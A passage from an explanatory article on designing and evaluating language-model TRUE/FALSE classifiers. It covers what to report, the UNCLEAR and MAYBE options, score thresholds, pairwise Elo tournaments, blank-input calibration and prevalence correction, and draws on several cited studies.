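Agreement with human labels can also mislead when raters had to choose one answer. Suppose raters would accept either answer on 100 ambiguous items but choose FALSE on 80 of them when forced to pick. A model that answers FALSE to every item agrees with the raters 80% of the time, and one that always answers TRUE agrees 20% of the time, although neither has made a mistake. The score measures whether the model defaults to the same answer as the raters in doubtful cases. This effect distorted the choice of judge models in the study by Guerdan and colleagues.

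### What to report

Readers can calculate a classifier's lean toward TRUE or FALSE from the four counts in its confusion matrix, but not from accuracy or F1 alone. Many studies omit these counts. Madeyski and colleagues reviewed 29 papers on literature screening with language models and found complete confusion matrices in only seven (24%), even after searching the supplementary files. Another four gave enough information to reconstruct them. Seventeen papers reported accuracy. Five papers claimed to measure the work saved, but none accounted for the consequences of missing studies.

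The 29 papers were a convenience sample, partly taken from two earlier reviews, and one researcher extracted the data, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole field. But the gap is wide enough that the general finding is probably right.

Studies need to count failed outputs separately, because how they treat them can change the result. Weng and colleagues could not read many of Gemini 3 Flash's replies. Its excess flip rate after equivalent rewrites was 7.6% when they left out the unreadable pairs and 26.6% when they counted each one as a flip, so they published both figures. In Yang and Wang's main test, Gemini 4 Argon rejected three of 20 impossible beams, accepted two and returned no answer to 15, mostly because it ran out of time. It rejected 15% of all the beams, or 60% of those it answered.

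How to count an unreadable or missing reply depends on how the answer will be used. Madeyski and colleagues count an unreadable screening verdict as "include", because a person would then read the paper. Yang and Wang never count a missing reply as a rejection, because software waiting for a warning would not have received one. The test should count these failures the same way the finished program will, and the log should keep the raw replies so that others can count them differently.

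If a second model sorts free-text replies into verdicts, its errors affect the result. Gupta and Tanwisuth used a small Llama model to classify responses, with further checks where its labels disagreed. A human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 responses. Before trusting a difference of a few points, researchers can estimate the classifier's error rate with little effort by reading a hundred replies by hand.

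Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that lists the settings behind a set of verdicts, and Madeyski and colleagues offer a similar template for screening. Combined with the points above, they suggest a log like this:

| What to log | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and date of the run | A provider's update can move the threshold while the prompt stays the same |
| Full prompt, including answer order and any earlier messages | Each of these can change verdicts |
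| Temperature, reasoning setting and number of runs | Readers need them to judge random variation |
| Parsing rule, retries and fallback verdict | Code may contain a default that the prompt does not |
| Raw replies and the number of failures in each group | Failures may be concentrated among positives or negatives |
| Counts of every verdict for clear positives, clear negatives and ambiguous items | Readers can then calculate any rate they need |

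The designer should repeat at least a short version of the test whenever one of the first four entries changes. If the items stay the same, the new run can be paired with the old one, so McNemar's test works for a model update as well as for a new sentence in the prompt.

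## Designs that keep unclear cases visible

A prompt with the instruction "if ambiguous, answer TRUE" requires the model both to identify ambiguous cases and to decide how to handle them. A TRUE answer then doesn't show whether the model found evidence or applied the default. Other designs separate these steps, but they require extra labels, model calls or reviewers' time.

### A third answer, with the default in code

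The simplest change lets the model report doubt and leaves the default to the program. A prompt for sorting posts might start out like this:

> Is this post an advertisement? Answer TRUE or FALSE. If the case is ambiguous, answer TRUE.

The revised version defines the category and adds an answer:

> An advertisement promotes a product or service that the poster sells or is paid to promote. Answer TRUE if the post fits this definition and FALSE if it does not. Answer UNCLEAR if you need a fact that the post does not give, or if the definition does not cover the case. After UNCLEAR, name the missing fact or the gap in the definition in ten words or fewer.

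For the café's "Finally got the glaze right", a good reply would be "UNCLEAR: does showing a product count as promoting it?" The program stores this reply. A separate line of code then turns UNCLEAR into TRUE for the review queue and counts how often it does so. In the worked example with 1,000 items, the model would return 80 TRUE, 200 UNCLEAR and 720 FALSE. Reviewers would still get 280 items, but they could see that 200 were there only because of the default. If that was too many, the designer could change the default without running the model again.

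The stated reason also helps resolve the unclear case. If a page is missing, the program can fetch it, and if the definition has a gap, someone can settle the question for all similar posts at once.

The main risk of offering an UNCLEAR option is that the model chooses it too often. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as an option to true/false logic questions that all had a definite answer. Three small commercial models, including GPT-5.4-nano, chose it 34.5% of the time, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Random words such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect as "Unknown", so the presence of an extra option mattered more than its meaning. In a separate comparison, the larger models overused the option less.

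When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the questions that had received that answer, the models got about 66% right. They take this as evidence that the models could have answered. But guessing would get 50% right, and the same models got about 79% of all the questions right without the option, so the questions they had marked "Unknown" were mostly harder ones. The published averages also imply that about 91% of the remaining true/false verdicts were correct. Allowing "Unknown" therefore helped somewhat to separate harder questions from easier ones, but it left a third of the questions without a true/false verdict.

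The model's reason for answering UNCLEAR also needs checking. When the models were asked why they had abstained, they gave an unanswerable question as the reason in 94.6% to 100% of cases, although every question had an answer. If a reply names a missing fact, the program or a reviewer should look for that fact in the document before treating it as absent.

Models can also use a third answer too rarely. In the earlier experiment with logic problems, GPT-4o recognised only 27% of the open problems as open, even though it could answer "unknown". Training may help. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model for writing a marker whenever a step in its reasoning seemed unreliable. The share of wrong answers for which the system searched outside documents rose from 15.1% to 88.2%. The method required fine-tuning, and the researchers tested it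 on factual questions, not on classification.

At a minute each, the 200 UNCLEAR items in the worked example take three hours and 20 minutes to review. If the model also answered UNCLEAR on 34.5% of the 800 clear items, there would be 476 items to review, which would take almost eight hours. The four-prompt test would reveal this overuse of UNCLEAR beforehand.

### A MAYBE from a second classifier

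A separate program can also decide which cases are doubtful. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha tested this in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (August 2026), a benchmark on 6,932 records from eight reviews of drugs. For each review, they trained a small classifier on part of the labelled records. It marked a new record MAYBE when its probabilities for "include" and "exclude" differed by less than 0.15. GPT-5.4-mini then made the decision and could answer only "include" or "exclude".

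The MAYBE class contained 14.5% of the records and 21.1% of the relevant ones. A person reading only those records would read about 13 abstracts for each relevant paper, compared with about 19 when reading records at random. A looser rule put 42.2% of the records and 53.1% of the relevant ones in the MAYBE class. Reviewers could set the rule according to how much time they have, but neither version concentrated the relevant papers very much.

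GPT-5.4-mini's average recall was 0.92 when the prompt included the classifier's scores for MAYBE records only, and 0.91 without them. Including the scores increased token use by 5%. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha recommend this design, but the difference in recall could easily be due to chance.

Rahgozar and Mortezaagha also tested whether the model could review its own doubtful decisions. If its first reply gave low or medium confidence, or contained a word such as "borderline", the program sent the record again with the classifier's scores and asked the model to reconsider. This second pass covered an average of 22.2% of records and never changed a decision. They conclude that current models can't resolve their own uncertain cases, and advise sending those cases to a person.

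The study's token counts suggest a possible fault in the program. The one-pass prompt used 324 tokens per record. Asking about a fifth of the records twice should have added about 90 tokens per record, but the two-pass runs averaged 323. The program saved replies for reuse, and as the paper describes it, the label on each saved reply didn't show whether it came from the first or second pass. The program may therefore have retrieved the first reply instead of asking again. Sending doubtful records to a person is still sensible, but the result is weak evidence that models never change their answers when asked again.

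### Scores in place of verdicts

A model that gives TRUE a probability of 51% returns the same verdict as one that gives it 99%. If the program keeps the probability, the designer can use labelled items to choose the threshold afterwards. To allow a false positive rate of 5%, for instance, the designer sets the threshold so that 5% of the labelled negatives score above it. The designer can also set two thresholds and have people review the items that score between them.

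Setting a strict threshold requires many labeled examples. With 200 negatives, a 1% false positive rate allows only two false positives, so the threshold depends almost entirely on the two highest-scoring negatives. Even with 1,000 negatives, only ten would score above the threshold.

A model's probabilities for the answer words make better scores than a confidence figure it writes down. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared the two by having QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, detect unsafe text. They set each threshold so that the model wrongly flagged at most 1% of safe texts. The table shows the average share of unsafe texts the model detected across nine datasets.

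| Source of the score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer word | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Confidence stated from 0 to 100 | 10.0% | 15.5% |

On several datasets, no unsafe texts were detected from the stated confidence at this threshold. Chegini and colleagues suggest that this happens because models state too few distinct values. If 3% of safe texts share the highest stated value, no threshold can flag unsafe texts with that value and keep the false positive rate at 1%.

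Reasoning usually raised overall accuracy but lowered detection at the strict threshold, because it pushed the probabilities toward 0 and 1 even when the verdict was wrong. In one case, the model initially gave a safe text a 9% probability of being unsafe, which rose to 99% as it reasoned. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning often helped. In a test of whether answers about COVID-19 matched their sources, the averaged score detected 79.2% of unsupported answers at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 26.6% without reasoning and 70.6% with it. Averaging requires running the model twice on each item.

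### Rankings from pairwise tournaments

Some providers don't reveal word probabilities. Yoon and colleagues get scores from the model's plain answers instead, by having it compare items in pairs. Each item starts with a rating of about 1,000, as a chess player might. In every round, the program pairs up the items, and the model picks the one in each pair that better fits the TRUE category. The ratings then change by the Elo rule from chess:

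expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

new rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected result)

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. When two items rated 1,000 are compared, the winner rises to 1,016 and the loser drops to 984. If they were compared again, the higher-rated item would gain only 14.5 points for winning but lose 17.5 for losing. After enough rounds, the ratings rank all the items, and unclear ones should end up near the middle.

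If the items are labelled, the ranking can be scored by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. This is the AUC in the earlier formula for d', and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.83 on the earlier grammar task and 0.85 on the medical claims. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.93 on the grammar task and 0.88 on the medical claims.

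F1 also improved over ordinary yes/no prompts. Llama's rose from 0.67 to 0.87 on grammar and from 0.50 to 0.67 on medical claims, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.90 to 0.91 and from 0.70 to 0.75. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the best threshold and round on the test items. Judging from the published rates, about 68% of the sentences were acceptable, so calling every sentence acceptable would give an F1 of 0.81. Much of Llama's gain on grammar could therefore come from correcting an overly strict threshold.

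The ratings stabilized after 10 to 20 rounds, and each round took about as much work as classifying every item once. A tournament therefore suits a fixed collection of documents better than a constant stream of new posts, because each new post would need several comparisons before it had a useful rating.

### Numerical certainty in the prompt

A designer could try to set the threshold by stating in the prompt how certain the model must be. Chegini and colleagues told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were "at least X% certain", with X between 60 and 99. On ToxicChat, a set of messages to chatbots, requiring 90% certainty raised QwQ-32B's detection rate with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% at a false positive rate of 1%. Another reasoning model, K2-Think, improved from 35.9% to 55.0%. Answering without reasoning still gave better detection overall.

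The improvement means that the added sentence helped the models rank unsafe texts above safe ones. It doesn't show that the models applied a threshold of 90%, because the researchers chose the actual threshold from the scores afterwards.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, from November 2026, tested whether models follow a stated confidence threshold when deciding whether to answer. The prompts told models to answer short factual questions only if their chance of being right was above the threshold. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one earned nothing, and abstaining earned points equal to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the 12 main models, all open and fairly small, abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered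 abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have increased it.

Abstention was already at 93% with the lower threshold, so it had little room to rise. Without the added line, abstention was far lower, but raising the threshold still reduced it by 5.5 points. In four other models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of questions, the rate rose by at most 3.4 points. Stronger models may do better, since the largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters and GPT-5.4 closely followed the stated penalties for errors in the medical triage study.

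The study also applied the threshold in code. It asked each model whether its answer was correct, took the probability of "yes", and used labelled questions to convert that into an estimated chance of being right. The models then answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The conversion didn't always transfer to new data. When it was fitted on one set of trivia questions and applied to another, the method scored worse at 0.75 than never answering. A designer therefore needs labelled examples of the kind of items the program will judge.

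### Blank inputs as a correction for answer bias

If a model favors one answer even when there is nothing to judge, the program can measure that bias and correct for it. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced the best-known method. The program replaces the item in the prompt with "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a missing word in turn, then averages each answer's probability across the three prompts. It divides each real item's probabilities by these averages and rescales them to add up to one.

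Suppose a model gives TRUE a probability of 0.30 and FALSE 0.70 when the input is blank, and 0.40 and 0.60 when the input is a post. Dividing the post's probabilities by the blank input's gives 1.33 for TRUE and 0.86 for FALSE, which rescale to 0.61 and 0.39, so the verdict changes from FALSE to TRUE. This correction only moves the threshold, since the ranking of the posts stays the same.

The method assumes that neither answer is right for a blank input. That is reasonable when the question is whether a film review is positive or negative. But for the advertisement question, a blank should get FALSE, so the correction would push real posts toward TRUE. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a similar failure in tasks that compare two texts. When both are "N/A", the model may reasonably answer that they match.

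Later methods use other reference points. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces "N/A" with random words from the texts to be classified. Batch calibration uses the average score of the items themselves, which tends to put about half of them on each side of the threshold. If only 5% of posts are advertisements, the method could flag far too many.

Recent tests suggest that these corrections help only when the model has already picked up the relevant evidence. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) examined cases where models that fill in text over several passes, instead of writing from left to right, gave nearly every item the same label. In nine of the cases that remained unsolved, the scores contained no information about the item, and every correction failed in eight of those nine. The test for a repair was lenient, since it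 required only that the share of positive answers fall between 20% and 80%, not that the answers be right.

*Zero-MELO* (2026) applied a blank correction to a model that recognises small gestures in video. The correction fixed 85.1% of the errors on crossed fingers and 41.9% of those on touching the face, but a large share of the errors across all gestures remained.

Some correction is still needed, since Hasan and colleagues found extreme leans toward yes or no in recent models. But none of these tests shows that using blank inputs improves TRUE-or-FALSE classification in current frontier models.

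### Correcting the total

Sometimes nobody needs to know which items are positive, only how many there are. The share of TRUE answers is made up of true positives and false positives:

share TRUE = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, published in 1978 for disease screening:

prevalence = (share TRUE + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

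In the worked example, the default of TRUE flagged 28% of items, with a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.80. The formula gives 0.08 / 0.80, or 10%, which is the true prevalence. It recovers the number of positives, 100 out of 1,000, but doesn't identify which of the 280 flagged items are positive.

The estimate is accurate only if the measured error rates are. A specificity measured on 200 labelled negatives could easily be wrong by five percentage points. If the true specificity were 0.75, the same 28% would imply a prevalence of 4%, and if it were 0.85, a prevalence of 15%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled answers were enough for an interval narrower than 0.1. But the corrected estimate in that example is zero, and the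 interval is narrower because it is cut off at zero.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from scientific reviewers were similar, and corrected the totals over 65,704 pairs. The correction used a specificity of 0.968, which came from only three mistakes on 94 labelled pairs and is compatible with a false positive rate from about 1% to 9%. Whenever the model called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the study set the corrected share to zero.

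Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when prevalence changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With a tie-breaking default, these rates may change. Suppose next month's posts are vaguer and 30% of negatives are ambiguous instead of 20%. Specificity falls to 0.70 and the share of TRUE answers rises to 37%. With the old error rates, the formula gives a prevalence of 21%, although the true prevalence is still 10%.

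*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where correcting a judge's verdicts made the estimate less accurate. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The shared rates were wrong because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. The correction also divides by the sum of the judge's sensitivity and specificity minus one. That sum was only 1.09 on Gemma's answers, so small errors in the rates become large errors in the estimate.

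Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ starts with the accuracy people measured on a labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's verdicts on all items and on that sample. The fraction shrinks when the judge is unreliable, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. In Fiedler's test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, at 14.9 points.

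No correction can help if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored customer transactions and flagged no problems in one batch. If a judge misses most problems, a count of zero gives almost no information about how many there are.

### When a plain default to TRUE is enough

A default of TRUE in the prompt is still a good design when a miss is serious and every flagged item gets a quick second check. In literature screening, someone reads the full text whether the model answered "include" or "unclear", so a third answer would mainly help decide what to read first. The default also needs no labelled scores or extra calls. The designer should still test how many items it adds, because the default is worthwhile only if the misses it prevents outweigh the added false alarms.

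The purpose of the list matters too. Yoon and colleagues contrast screening with case-finding, where almost all the selected items should be correct. A researcher studying deaths outside hospital may want every possible case and accept some false ones. A team recruiting for a clinical trial wants patients who meet the criteria, but a default of TRUE would also list patients whose records don't show whether they do.
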